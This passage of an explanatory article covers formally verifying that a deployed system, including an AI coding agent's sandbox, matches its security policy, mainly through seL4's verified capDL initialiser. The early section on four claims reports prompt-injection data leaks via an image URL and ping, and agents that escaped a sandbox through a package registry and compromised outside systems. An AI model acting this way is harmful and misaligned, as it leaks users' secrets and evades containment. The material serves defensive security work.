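# Verifying That a Deployed System Configuration Matches Its Security Policy

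## From an intended policy to a running system: what has to be verified

A security policy sets out what a computer system may and may not do, such as which files a program may write, which machines it may contact, and whose data it may read. Verifying a configuration against a policy means showing, by mathematical proof where possible, that the settings on a running system have the effect the policy calls for. This differs from verifying software, because a correct program can run with the wrong settings. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Secure architectures on a verified microkernel*, Boyton observed that a system's security depends on its initial configuration, and that most systems used hand-written, ad-hoc code to set it up.

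The seL4 microkernel, a small operating-system core that leaves most services to ordinary programs, has a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns against inferring from a verified kernel that the whole system enforces isolation, because isolation also depends on the system's design and initialisation. According to the list of known caveats for seL4, the security proofs hold only if the system is configured correctly.

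Five things lie between a wish and a protected machine:

- The intended policy is what the people responsible want the system to allow and forbid, before anyone has formalised it.
- The declarative specification describes the target state of the system and leaves open the steps that lead there.
- The provisioning procedure is the program or sequence of calls that brings the system from its starting state to the specified one.
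- The deployed state is the configuration that exists on the running system, whatever the configuration files contain.
- Enforcement is the work of a kernel, or of a runtime (a program that runs other programs and controls what they can reach), which allows or blocks each action according to the deployed state.

### A coding agent as the running example

A coding agent is an AI model inside a program that lets it edit files, run commands and call web services. Suppose its owners want to let it write only in the directory `/work`, read the system libraries, send GET requests (web requests meant for fetching) to one code host, and hold one read-only token for one repository. They want to forbid everything else. No single setting can express this policy, which requires at least five settings that must be consistent with each other.

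| Setting | Where it takes effect | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Mounts | Host kernel | `/work` writable, system libraries read-only, no other host directory visible |
| System-call filter | Host kernel | The requests a process may make to the kernel, without those that could change the mounts |
| Network rules | Firewall and proxy | One destination, with GET as the only method |
| Tool rules | Policy gate, a component outside the model that allows or denies each proposed tool call | No tool that writes elsewhere or reaches the network by another route |
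| Token scope | The code host's own servers | Read access to one repository |

The settings also depend on one another. The sandbox's mounts do not restrict a tool that runs outside it, so a bad tool rule can expose files even when the mount table is correct. A firewall that filters only by network address cannot distinguish a GET from a POST inside an encrypted connection, so enforcing the limit on methods requires a proxy that can read the request. If the token allows writes, that proxy is the only thing preventing them from reaching the repository.

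### Four claims and how each can fail

Each step from the intended policy to the running system depends on a separate claim, and the system can still be insecure if the owners establish only three of the four. The intent claim is that the specification permits what the owners wanted and nothing more. The provisioning claim is that the procedure produces a state that conforms to the specification. The persistence claim is that the state continues to conform through updates, manual changes and the agent's own actions. The enforcement claim is that the kernel or runtime gives the state its assumed meaning, for example by refusing every write to a mount marked read-only.

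The intent claim may fail for the "GET only" rule. The owners may have chosen it because they want the agent to fetch code and send nothing out, but the agent chooses the address it requests, and an address can contain data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS application in which planted instructions made the application load an invisible image whose address included the user's data. The paper also describes a case with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains but mistakenly let `ping` run without it. A prompt hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and pass them to `ping`, whose name look-up sent them to the attacker's server. The approval rule worked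 as written, but it was wrong to exempt `ping`. In the running example, the restriction to one host limits the leak to whatever an attacker can observe there, which may be nothing.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the criterion for the intent claim, which requires the natural-language policy and the formal policy to agree on every authorisation decision in every state the deployment can reach. Nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous, and the paper concedes that any automatic judge of this agreement is probabilistic. The intent claim therefore cannot be strictly proved, but a proof can derive consequences of the specification that the owners can read and, if necessary, reject.

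The provisioning claim could fail if the set-up script, which needs an administrator's token to create the read-only one, leaves the administrator's token in an environment variable that the agent inherits. The agent would then have every permission in the specification, plus administrator access that the specification does not grant.

Failures of persistence are harder to notice. For example, an engineer debugging a failed download might add a second host to the proxy's list and forget to remove it. The resulting difference between the policy and the running configuration is usually called drift.

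For the enforcement claim, the simplest error is a system-call filter that blocks one call for writing files but allows another with the same effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports a larger failure during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI. A sandbox restricted the agents' direct connections, but the agents found that a shared package registry (a service for downloading software libraries) would make requests on their behalf. They used it to reach arbitrary internet addresses and to pass messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and they went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every request must pass the policy check.

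### Conformance

Conformance is the stated relation between the deployed state and the specification. Requiring the two to be equal is usually too strict. Andronick, Boyton and Klein (2012), in *Formal System Verification*, encountered this problem when they set out to verify a program that builds seL4 systems from specifications. Their specifications refer to objects by name, whereas the running system has memory addresses, which an allocator picks only at start-up. The set-up program also stays in memory after it has finished, dormant and isolated, so the final state contains objects that the specification lacks. Their comparison ignores the field of each thread that encodes the kernel call the thread is requesting, because the proof guarantees nothing about that field's content. Equality would also be too strict for the coding agent's sandbox, because process numbers and the token's secret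 string differ on every run and the files in `/work` are supposed to change.

A workable definition, modelled on theirs, goes as follows. A state *s* conforms to a specification *S* if there is a mapping φ from the names in *S* to the objects in *s* such that

1. φ sends different names to different objects;
2. for every name *n* in *S*, the object φ(*n*) matches the description of *n*, once φ has replaced names by addresses and apart from an agreed list of ignored fields;
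3. every other object in *s* is a known leftover that can no longer act.

If condition 1 failed, two message channels that the specification keeps separate could be one channel in memory, and two programs that should not communicate could do so. The administrator's token violates condition 3. The documentation of seL4's *capDL Loader*, the C program that does the set-up in practice, states the same idea for capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that name an object and carry rights to it. According to the documentation, the final state contains only the specified objects and capabilities, plus capabilities that remain inert in the loader after it terminates.

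The list of ignored fields needs as much scrutiny as the rest of the definition. A relation that ignores environment variables would accept the sandbox with the administrator's token in it, so a valid proof of conformance would not show that the sandbox is secure.

### The provisioning claim as a Hoare triple

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a program achieves. In its present form it reads {P} Q {R}, where Q is the program, P the precondition and R the postcondition. It means: if P is true before Q runs, and Q finishes, then R is true afterwards. The provisioning claim fits it directly:

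`{initial state} provision(spec) {state conforms to spec}`

The triple does not cover a machine that starts in some other state, such as one that still holds mounts from an earlier job. It also requires a specification that a machine can realise. Andronick and colleagues assume the specification is "well-formed", which excludes, among other things, objects with more slots than their size allows.

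A triple also does not guarantee that the procedure finishes, so a script that loops forever satisfies every triple. Logicians call this kind of claim partial correctness. Hoare settled for proving it and left the implementation to give a warning when it had to abandon a program. That is not quite enough for provisioning, because a script that fails halfway may leave the network open and the rules missing. Andronick and colleagues said they wanted their initialiser either to fail safely or to produce the specified state. For the coding agent, failing safely would mean that the agent never starts.

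Two of Hoare's inference rules do much of the work. By the rule of composition, {P} Q₁ {R₁} and {R₁} Q₂ {R} together give {P} Q₁; Q₂ {R}, so one can verify the mounts, the network rules and the token step by step, provided that each step leaves what the next one needs. The rule of consequence allows a weaker postcondition in place of a stronger one. If "the state conforms to the specification" implies "the agent cannot write outside `/work`", then

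`{initial state} provision(spec) {the agent cannot write outside /work}`

follows at once. The implication carries a heavy load, though, because it holds only if the specification contains the right rules and the kernel enforces them as assumed.

Persistence has the same form, {state conforms} *operation* {state conforms}, and must hold for every operation that anyone can perform later. On an ordinary server, an administrator can perform operations that can make a conforming state nonconforming, so the owners also need repeated checks.

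### Solvers, theorem provers and refinement

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, or shows that none exist. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by de Moura and Bjørner, explains that some problems need a richer language than plain true-or-false logic, with a supporting theory, such as arithmetic, to give the formulas meaning. Suppose the coding agent's write rule accepts any path that begins with `/work`. The owners can ask the solver for a path that the rule accepts but that does not begin with `/work/`. It can return `/workspace`, which shows them that the rule is missing a slash. The documentation for one such solver, Z3's *SMT solving*, lists three possible answers: "sat" (a solution exists, here a violation), "unsat" (none exists) and "unknown", which can mean that the solver ran out of time. Only "unsat"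 is a proof, and it applies to the formula, so somebody still has to show that the formula describes the real rules. *ClawLess*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies a solver to the sandbox policies of AI agents. It requires, among other properties, that a downloaded script never has more permissions on any object than the agent, and that the agent never has more than the monitor that watches it.

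A theorem prover, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. People usually supply the argument, with some automatic help. This takes far more labour than a solver query but can give a more general result. For example, a person can prove by induction that a provisioning procedure works for every well-formed specification. A typical solver query covers only one set of rules and has to be rerun when the rules change. Errors in the checker are a small worry. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* points out that Isabelle/HOL is designed to minimise the code one has to trust and that a separate small program can recheck its proofs, and it rates the assurance of the solver Z3 lower.

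A refinement proof shows that an abstract model of a system allows every behaviour of a more concrete description, such as the C code. A Hoare triple proved about the model then also holds for the code, which is useful because abstract models are much easier to reason about. The method has limits, because not every security property takes the form of a Hoare triple. Without a refinement proof, a theorem about the model is not guaranteed to hold for the program people run. For example, *Formally verified system initialisation* (Boyton, Andronick and colleagues, 2013) gives a proof about a formal model of the seL4 initialiser, but according to the seL4 loader's documentation, that proof does not extend to the C implementation.

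### Proofs compared with tests, linters and audits

A test runs the system on chosen cases. *Parallax* (2026) describes a good test for sandboxes, in which the software probes at every start-up for access that the agent should not have and refuses to start if any probe succeeds. A failed attempt to write to `/etc` shows only that one write failed on one occasion, and a path nobody tried may be open. But the probes exercise the real kernel and mounts, including their faults, whereas a proof only assumes they are sound. This is a reason to run such probes even on a system with proofs.

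A linter reads configuration files and compares them with a list of known mistakes. It takes little effort to run, but it misses any mistake that is not on the list and any difference between the files and the machine. In an audit, people examine and judge a sample of settings and records at a certain date. They can also ask the owners what they meant, so an audit is one of the few methods that provide any evidence about the intent claim.

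A proof covers every case in its model, but it takes a lot of effort to produce. In 1969, Hoare expected that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques arrived. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that AI coding agents could now reduce the effort enough to verify many infrastructure components, though it notes that formal verification cannot eliminate all risks.

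### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for the security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means depended upon. For its kernel proofs, seL4 lists about 340 lines of ARM assembly, some 1,200 lines of boot code, the hardware, and any device that writes to memory directly, among other things. Lu and colleagues assume that their enforcement software and hardware are free of vulnerabilities, though they admit that no such software or hardware exists in practice. The "formally verified" policies they describe are therefore enforced by software and hardware that are only assumed to be secure.

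The coding agent has a different trusted base for each permission. Preventing it from writing outside `/work` depends on the host kernel, the sandbox software, the hardware and every tool that runs outside the sandbox. Preventing its token from changing the repository depends on an access check on the code host's servers, which the owners cannot inspect. No proof about the owners' own machine will remove the need to trust that check.

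## A verified initialiser: building a seL4 system from its specification

The provisioning claim has a machine-checked proof on seL4. After booting, the kernel starts a single ordinary program, the initialiser, which reads a specification and creates everything listed in it. In 2013, Boyton and colleagues proved that a formal model of this program produces a state that conforms to the specification. Their proof relies on seL4 having only a few kinds of kernel object and a formal model of the operations on them, and Linux has no comparable model.

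### Objects and capabilities

A thread, a single running sequence of instructions, needs a capability for nearly everything it does on seL4. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) lists six system calls, five of which require a capability. The sixth only returns control of the processor to the scheduler. The kernel keeps all capabilities in memory that programs cannot access. To use one, a thread gives the number of a slot in its own store of capabilities, and the kernel checks whether the capability in that slot carries the necessary right.

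The main kinds of object are:

- A thread control block (TCB) represents a thread and holds the capabilities to its capability store and its address space.
- A CNode is a row of slots, each of which can hold one capability. One CNode, or several linked ones, make up a thread's capability space.
- A frame is a piece of physical memory. Page tables and page directories arrange frames into the virtual address space that a program sees.
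- An endpoint is a channel between threads. Sending needs the write right and receiving needs the read right. An asynchronous endpoint carries only signals.
- Untyped memory is free memory. A capability to it lets the holder ask the kernel to turn it into other objects, an operation called retyping.

At boot, the kernel reserves the memory it needs and gives the initialiser capabilities to all the rest, as untyped memory. After that, it creates new objects only when a program requests them. The protection state (the part of the system's state that determines who may access what) therefore starts almost empty and grows through requests that a proof can cover one at a time.

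### capDL, a language for protection states

Older capability systems such as KeyKOS and EROS had no document listing who held which capability. This was implicit in the set-up code, so checking a system's security first required analysing that code. In *capDL*, Kuz, Klein and colleagues (2010) proposed describing the distribution explicitly in a "capability distribution language". Real systems are large enough to make such a description worthwhile. Boyton and colleagues cite one with about 3,500 objects and 3,600 capabilities, which took 2,500 lines of hand-written code to set up.

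A capDL specification lists objects and then capabilities. The following is a lightly adapted version of their example, in which two threads share a channel:

```
objects {
  channel     = aep
  alice_tcb   = tcb ()
  alice_cnode = cnode (2 bits)
  bob_tcb     = tcb ()
  bob_cnode   = cnode (2 bits)
}
caps {
  alice_cnode { 0x0: channel (W) }
  bob_cnode   { 0x2: channel (R) }
  alice_tcb   { cspace: alice_cnode (guard: 0, guard_size: 30) }
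  bob_tcb     { cspace: bob_cnode (guard: 0, guard_size: 30) }
}
```

The channel is an asynchronous endpoint (`aep`). Slot 0 of Alice's CNode holds a capability to it with the write right, so her thread can send signals, and slot 2 of Bob's CNode holds one with the read right, so his thread can wait for them. Each CNode has four slots, so two bits of a 32-bit capability address select the slot, and the guard setting requires the other 30 to be zero. The example leaves out address spaces, which a complete specification must include for every thread.

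The specification amounts to a graph with objects as nodes and capabilities as edges:

```
alice_tcb → alice_cnode —write→ channel ←read— bob_cnode ← bob_tcb
```

The graph shows that Alice has no capability to Bob's thread or his CNode. Neither thread can create new objects, because neither holds untyped memory.

On seL4, a thread can read any memory page that its page tables map, even if it holds no capability to that page. capDL records these mappings as additional capabilities inside the page tables, so the graph still contains the whole protection state. A specification used for security analysis only needs to show which frames of physical memory a program can reach, but one used by an initialiser must also give the virtual address at which each frame should appear.

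### The phases of initialisation

*Final Report for AOARD Grant #FA2386-11-1-4070* (Andronick, Boyton and Klein, 2012) describes the initialiser as a sequence of separate phases, a structure chosen partly because it makes the state at each point easy to specify.

1. **Read the boot information.** The initialiser learns from the kernel which regions of untyped memory exist and which slots in its own capability space are free. It also extracts the list of objects from the specification.
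2. **Create the objects.** For each name in the list, it asks the kernel to retype some untyped memory into an object of the right type and size. If one region has no room, it tries the next. It puts the new capability in a free slot and records which slot belongs to which name.
3. **Duplicate capabilities.** It makes second copies of certain capabilities, above all those to CNodes, and keeps them in its own capability space.
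4. **Set up the address spaces.** It maps page tables into page directories and frames into page tables.
5. **Set up the threads.** It gives each TCB its capability space, address space, message buffer and priority.
6. **Fill the capability spaces.** It goes through every slot of every CNode and installs the capability that the specification lists there.
7. **Start the threads.** It sets each thread's first instruction and stack address, makes the thread runnable, and then goes dormant.

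In the example, Alice, Bob and the channel all exist after phase 2, but neither thread can use the channel until phase 6. The C version in Boyton's thesis adds separate steps for hardware interrupts.

The order in which the initialiser creates the objects does not affect security, but it can affect memory use, because seL4 places each object at an address that is a multiple of its size, which may leave gaps. Andronick and colleagues conjecture that creating the objects from largest to smallest wastes the least memory, but they did not try to prove it, and their model creates the objects in the order listed.

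### Why copying must come before moving

seL4 distinguishes the original capability, which the kernel issues when it creates an object, from copies of it. The original carries more authority, since its holder can delete the object completely. Some components need this authority, so a specification can require an original in a particular slot. There is only one original per object, and the initialiser has to move it out of its own capability space to deliver it.

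Suppose Carol's CNode should hold the original capability to an endpoint and Dave's should hold a copy. If the initialiser fills Carol's CNode first, it has nothing left to copy for Dave. It could copy the original from Carol's CNode, but then it would need to track where every capability had gone. The initialiser avoids this by going through all the CNodes twice, installing every copy on the first pass and moving every original on the second.

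A similar problem explains the duplicates in phase 3. The initialiser needs a capability to a CNode in order to put anything into it. Once it has moved its original capability for CNode A into CNode B, it can no longer fill A directly. Reordering the moves does not always avoid this problem. In Boyton's example specification, two CNodes hold capabilities to each other. If both of these have to be originals, the first move leaves the initialiser without the capability it needs for the second. With a duplicate of each CNode capability, it can make the moves in any order.

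Alice's and Bob's capabilities to the channel are both copies. The kernel operation the initialiser uses to copy capabilities takes a list of rights, so it can make a write-only or read-only copy of a full capability, but the operation for moving capabilities can't restrict their rights. The full-rights original therefore has to stay somewhere that neither thread can reach. Boyton's example contains an extra CNode, apparently for this purpose, that belongs to no thread and holds a full-rights capability to the shared endpoint.

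### The theorem

In simplified notation, the theorem that Boyton and colleagues proved is as follows. If `spec` is well-formed and n₁, …, nₖ are all the names in it, each listed once, then

```
{ the boot information is valid for spec }
    init_system(spec)
{ there is an injective mapping φ, defined for exactly n₁, …, nₖ, such that
    initialised(n₁, φ) ∗ … ∗ initialised(nₖ, φ) ∗ leftovers(φ) }
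```

φ maps names to memory addresses, as in the definition of conformance, and "injective" means that no two names share an address. `initialised(n, φ)` means that the object at φ(n) matches its description, and `leftovers(φ)` describes the initialiser's own objects.

Suppose φ maps `channel` to address 5000. Then Alice's slot 0 must contain a write capability to the object at 5000, and Bob's slot 2 must contain a read capability to the same object. An initialiser that mistakenly created two channels and gave one to each thread would violate the theorem, because a single φ has to work for the whole specification.

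The star is the separating conjunction, an "and" that also requires its two sides to describe separate parts of memory. In the theorem, the parts joined by stars together describe all the objects on the system. If the initialiser had created an object that is neither in the specification nor among its own, no part of the formula would describe it.

The leftover capabilities include the duplicates from phase 3 and any originals that the initialiser did not hand out. A program that held them could rewrite most of the system. They are harmless as long as the initialiser never runs again and no other program can access them. A well-formed specification can only contain capabilities to objects that it lists, so in the finished state none of the new threads has a capability to the initialiser's thread or its CNode.

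In 2012 the result was still a proposition without a complete proof. Andronick and colleagues had finished the definitions and worked through the most complicated phase, which fills the capability spaces, but their project ended before they had covered the rest. Their version also assumed the mapping φ from the start. In the completed theorem, a suitable φ exists once the initialiser has finished. This is more accurate because the initialiser gets the addresses only as it creates the objects.

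The theorem is a partial-correctness result. According to Klein and colleagues, the initialiser either halts the system, which is a safe way to fail, or leaves it in a conforming state.

### Well-formed specifications

Some of the conditions for a well-formed specification rule out systems that cannot exist on seL4. In the 2012 version, each capability must point to an object in the specification and match that object's type, each object must have exactly the slots that its type and size allow, and a capability to a memory frame must be either read-only or read-write. A capability to an asynchronous endpoint cannot carry the grant right, which lets a sender pass on capabilities, because such an endpoint does not transfer capabilities.

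Other conditions reflect the limits of the initialiser. The most restrictive one forbids the specification from giving any component a capability to untyped memory. Components then cannot create objects after start-up, so the proof applies only to systems with a fixed structure. The 2012 conditions therefore exclude some real designs, such as a secure access controller built on seL4. Klein and colleagues show its capability graph, in which a router manager and a controller both hold untyped memory so that they can allocate more as they run. In 2014, Klein and colleagues still listed handing out untyped memory as a limitation.

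A program can check well-formedness before the initialiser runs, so a system designer with no training in formal methods can find out whether the theorem will apply.

### How separation logic divides the proof

Ordinary Hoare logic makes a proof like this awkward. A triple for "set up Alice's thread" has to state what changes and that Bob's thread, both CNodes, the channel and everything else stay the same. Every later step needs a similar list. Separation logic, which John Reynolds introduced, avoids these lists by using the separating conjunction. The statement P ∗ Q is true of a piece of memory *h* if *h* divides into two non-overlapping parts, with P true of one and Q true of the other.

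For the kernel operation that writes a capability into a slot, Andronick and colleagues proved this triple:

```
{ slot ↦ old ∗ R }  set_cap(slot, new)  { slot ↦ new ∗ R }
```

The arrow ↦ means "contains", and R can be any statement about the rest of memory. Since the triple holds for every R, the operation cannot have changed anything outside the slot. Many separation logics have a rule, the frame rule, for adding such an R to any triple. The seL4 team's representation of the kernel in Isabelle did not provide one, so they proved the property separately for each of the kernel's basic functions and used those proofs to derive it for more complicated ones.

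Most phases of the initialiser are loops over a list of objects. Write P(x) for "x is empty", Q(x) for "x is finished" and f(x) for the code that initialises x. Suppose someone has proved for a single object that

```
{ P(x) ∗ R }  f(x)  { Q(x) ∗ R }     for every R.
```

The proof for the whole loop then needs no further knowledge of what f does. With two threads, it goes like this:

1. Before the loop, P(alice) ∗ P(bob) ∗ R holds.
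2. The code runs on Alice's thread. The triple applies with P(bob) ∗ R as the rest of memory, so afterwards Q(alice) ∗ P(bob) ∗ R holds.
3. The code runs on Bob's thread, with Q(alice) ∗ R as the rest of memory. Afterwards Q(alice) ∗ Q(bob) ∗ R holds.

The argument is the same for three thousand threads.

The logic has to separate the slots within an object as well as whole objects, because the initialiser fills a CNode in two passes. The first pass installs the copies and the second installs the originals, so the CNode is half finished between them. In 2012, the team separated slots by attaching to each object a record of which slots a statement "owns". By 2013, they had split the objects up completely, giving each slot its own entry in a memory indexed by pairs such as (Alice's TCB, slot 1). An object is finished if its fields and all its slots are finished, so the proof about a CNode reduces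 to a proof about one slot and one kernel call.

The proof is much longer than the program. Boyton and colleagues report about 400 lines for the model of the initialiser, 8,100 for the proof of its correctness, and another 10,500 for the behaviour of the kernel calls it uses. The work on kernel calls could be reused for other programs on seL4.

The scheduler does not fit into separate parts, because it can pick any thread in the system to run next. In 2012 the proof relied on an invariant that the initialiser is the only thread running. According to seL4's *CapDL API Proofs*, the proofs about kernel calls treat the kernel as a library that the program calls directly and do not cover scheduling. This is reasonable for most of the initialiser's run, because no other thread can start before the last phase. During that phase, however, Alice's thread is ready to run before Bob's, and the theorem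 does not cover what happens if the kernel switches to Alice's thread then.

### From the proved algorithm to the loader in use

The initialiser's model makes kernel calls, and their effects in the model must agree with their effects on the real kernel. seL4's *CapDL Refinement Proof* shows that the kernel's main specification correctly implements a simpler model, in which each call acts on a capDL graph. Together with the proof about the kernel's C code, this means that the code behaves as the initialiser's proof assumes.

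The initialiser itself has no such connection. The team always meant to write it in C and prove that the C program refines the model. *System initialisation*, a project page from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, lists refining user-level code as a research challenge. Boyton and colleagues left the refinement proof to future work in 2013, as did Klein and colleagues in 2014. The C code in Boyton's thesis follows the model closely, phase by phase, and the loader has only three source files, so a careful reader can compare the code with the model. But that reader could miss a wrong index or an overflow, the kinds of error that the proof of the kernel's code rules out.

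The loader also accepts specifications that are not well-formed as the theorem defines it. These specifications can use additional features that seL4 keeps for debugging, prototyping and systems that do not need verification. A successful load therefore does not show that the theorem applies to the resulting system, so someone has to check separately that the specification is well-formed.

The theorem also does not cover the translation of the capDL text into C data, which the build process links into the loader. An error in the translator could give the loader a different specification from the one that people reviewed. The theorem does not cover the contents of memory either, because capDL describes only which objects exist and who can reach them. If the build put the wrong program into Alice's frames, the state would still conform to the specification, and that program would have Alice's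 capabilities and no others.

One partial remedy is to compare the running system's protection state with the specification. A seL4 kernel compiled in debug mode can write out that state in capDL. The comparison would catch an error in either the translator or the loader, but it tests only the debug build of the one system that the developers ran.

Most people who use the loader do not write capDL by hand. CAmkES, a framework for building seL4 systems out of components, lets them describe the components and the connections between them. It then generates the capDL specification and uses the C loader to set up the system at start-up. A designer working with components would want a proof that the generated capDL contains exactly the connections in the CAmkES description. *L4.verified*, the repository of the seL4 proofs, contains an initial formalisation of CAmkES, marked as work in progress.

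The seL4 project also has a newer initialiser in Rust and a simpler framework called Microkit for systems with a fixed structure. The theorem is about an algorithm, so it applies to a program that implements the algorithm only if that program has its own refinement proof.

The proof about the model is still used and maintained. seL4's *CapDL User-level system initialiser* shows changes up to July 2025, when the maintainers excluded a new type of capability from well-formed specifications, noting that they meant to relax this later. Without this exclusion, they would have had to extend the proof to the new type immediately, or the proof would have failed. The exclusion keeps the theorem true but widens the gap between what the kernel offers and what the verified initialiser can set up.

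### From a correct start to a lasting guarantee

The theorem covers only the moment the initialiser finishes. Afterwards the threads run and make kernel calls, some of which change who holds which capability. The take-grant model from the 1970s describes such changes. If Alice holds a capability to Bob with the take right, she can acquire any capability that Bob holds. With the grant right, she can pass her own capabilities to Bob. One can trace these possible transfers through the capability graph to calculate the most authority each party could ever obtain. Boyton formalised an extended version of the model in Isabelle to bring it closer to real systems such as seL4.

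Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel enforces bounds of this kind, expressed as a policy graph. Each object gets a label, and one label can cover thousands of objects, so the policy graph is much smaller than the capDL graph. The example needs only three labels: A for Alice's thread, CNode and memory; B for Bob's; and C for the channel. The edges carry abstract rights. A may send signals to C, B may receive from C, and each label has full authority over itself.

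A policy at this level also captures indirect effects that are easy to miss in a list of capabilities. Alice has no capability to Bob's thread, but she can change its state, because a signal on the channel wakes Bob if he is waiting for one. The policy allows this because A has the right to send and B has the right to receive.

A state *s* refines a policy *p* if no subject (a thread or a group of threads with the same label) has more authority in *s* than *p* gives it. To check whether a capDL specification refines a policy, one translates the capDL graph into a policy graph and compares the result with the policy. This is sound because Klein and colleagues also proved that translating the kernel's full state directly into a policy gives the same result as translating it into capDL first and then into a policy. capDL therefore leaves out nothing that the policy depends on.

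The policy has to satisfy three conditions of its own:

- The subject that is currently running must not have the Control right over any other label. With Control, it could determine everything the other does, for example by writing to its registers.
- No label may have the Grant right over another.
- Every label must have full authority over itself.

The example policy satisfies all of them. If Alice could send capabilities to Bob, the designer would have to put both under one label, and the theorems would not guarantee that either is protected from the other.

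Authority confinement is the theorem that if a state refines the policy, the state after any kernel call by the running subject also refines it. The integrity theorem limits what the call can change. For example, the right to write to a memory page permits changes only to that page, and the right to read permits no changes.

Used together, the theorems give a result for the whole life of the system:

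1. By the initialiser theorem, the first state conforms to the specification, and the translation shows that it refines the policy.
2. By the integrity theorem, the first kernel call changes only what the policy permits.
3. By authority confinement, the state after the call still refines the policy, so the same argument applies to the next call, and to every one after that.

Even if Alice's program is entirely hostile, it can alter only its own objects and send signals on the channel, which may wake Bob. No code it runs or kernel call it makes can write to Bob's memory. If the assumptions hold, these theorems establish the persistence claim for seL4's protection state without repeated checks. The first step still has the weakness described earlier, because the theorem about the initial state concerns the model of the initialiser.

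The theorems do not apply to trusted subjects, which may hold more authority than the conditions allow. Their code needs a separate proof that they do not abuse that authority. This would matter for the coding agent because seL4 has no files, so a program called a file server would have to decide on each of the agent's requests and enforce rules such as "write only in `/work`". The kernel's theorems could establish that the agent cannot bypass the file server, but not that the file server applies the rules correctly.

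Klein and colleagues proved authority confinement and integrity for seL4's abstract specification, and both properties carried over to the C code by refinement. The work took four months and 7.4 person-months, which is little for a result about a whole kernel.

### Information flow

The integrity theorem limits what Alice can change, but not what she can find out. Reading leaves no trace in memory, so comparing the state before and after a call cannot detect it. Klein and colleagues instead compare two imagined runs. Everything that Alice may observe starts out the same in both. If information may flow to Alice from whoever is currently running, everything that belongs to them is also the same. The rest of the system can differ in any way. If the two runs always look the same to Alice after the next step, she has learnt nothing she should not know.

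The permitted flows follow mechanically from the access policy. Information may flow from one subject to another if the first can affect anything that the second can observe. In the example, it may flow from Alice to Bob. The asynchronous channel helps keep the flow one-way, because a sender on an ordinary endpoint waits until the receiver is ready and so learns something about the receiver.

The original kernel did not satisfy this property, because one partition's activity could influence when the scheduler ran another. (A partition is a subject together with what it can observe.) Klein and colleagues replaced the scheduler with one that runs each partition on a fixed timetable.

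They also had to change the specification, because refinement does not automatically preserve secrecy. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A program that chooses the value according to a secret bit satisfies this specification but leaks the secret. The team therefore removed every free choice whose outcome a partition could see. The information-flow proof took about 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went into making the specification deterministic and repairing the older proofs. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

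The theorem adds restrictions on the system's configuration. All interrupts except the timer's must be off, so a device driver has to repeatedly check its device for events. No partition may have the authority to destroy an object that it shares with another, because the other partition could detect the object's destruction, which could then serve as a signal.

### What the guarantee assumes

The security theorems depend on the kernel proof's trusted computing base, which also includes processor cache management. For some configurations, a further proof connects the kernel's binary to its C code, so the theorems do not need to assume that the compiler is correct. That proof relies partly on SMT solvers, so the complete argument is not carried out in a single theorem prover.

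Devices with direct memory access, such as network cards, are a practical difficulty. They read and write memory without involving the processor, so page tables do not constrain them. The theorems assume that direct memory access is off. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, call this the strongest restriction on how people can configure the system. They hoped to relax it with IOMMUs, hardware units that limit which memory a device can reach.

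The secrecy result does not cover timing channels, because the formal models do not represent time and include little about caches. If a program can learn what another has left in the cache by timing its own memory accesses, information has leaked even though the theorem holds. Information can also leak through any undocumented hardware feature that two partitions can use and the kernel never touches. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully exclude timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and that the best one can do is reduce how much information they carry, according to the risk in each deployment. Timing channels do not affect the integrity result, so it is the more dependable of the two guarantees.

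Finally, each theorem applies only to particular versions of the kernel. In 2014, the verified versions ran on ARMv6 and ARMv7 processors. The version for Intel's x86 had no proof, and the multicore version was experimental. seL4's current guide to the proofs says the 2014 paper's technical concepts still apply, and the project has since extended its kernel proofs to newer processors. But the build instructions for the initialiser's proof and the capDL refinement proof give only the ARM configuration. Someone who runs seL4 on another processor may therefore have a verified kernel but no proof that connects it to the capDL specification.

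## Provisioning ordinary servers, networks and clouds from a specification

Few organisations run seL4. Most set up Linux servers and cloud services with configuration tools, which also take a declarative specification and compute the steps needed to carry it out. No widely used tool has a theorem like the one for the seL4 initialiser. Researchers have proved narrower properties, such as that a specification gives the same result regardless of the order in which the tool applies the steps, or that a set of firewall rules matches a network policy.

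### From declaration to action in Puppet, NixOS and Terraform

Puppet configures servers from specifications called manifests, which list resources such as packages, files and user accounts, and the state each should have. The order of the list does not matter. Users state dependencies separately, and Puppet builds a graph with resources as nodes and dependencies as edges. It then works through the graph in any order the edges allow, using the machine's ordinary tools, such as the package manager `apt`. A background process typically reapplies the manifest at intervals. This corrects drift caused by manual fixes, a problem Weiss, Guha and Brun describe in *Tortoise*.

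NixOS is a Linux distribution that stores every package and configuration in its own location and never changes it. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) notes that this design forces authors to make all dependencies explicit. Two packages cannot overwrite each other's files, so the order in which NixOS builds unrelated packages should not affect the result. However, administrators have to adopt a new distribution to use NixOS, whereas Puppet works with their existing systems.

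Terraform creates servers, networks and access rules at cloud providers. It keeps a state file that records which real object belongs to which name in the specification, much like the mapping φ in the definition of conformance. The `plan` command compares the specification with the state file and with what the provider currently reports, then lists the objects to create, change or delete. The `apply` command makes these changes through calls to the provider, in an order that follows the dependency graph, and updates the state file.

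### Determinism, idempotence and convergence

Three properties help to describe how such a tool behaves:

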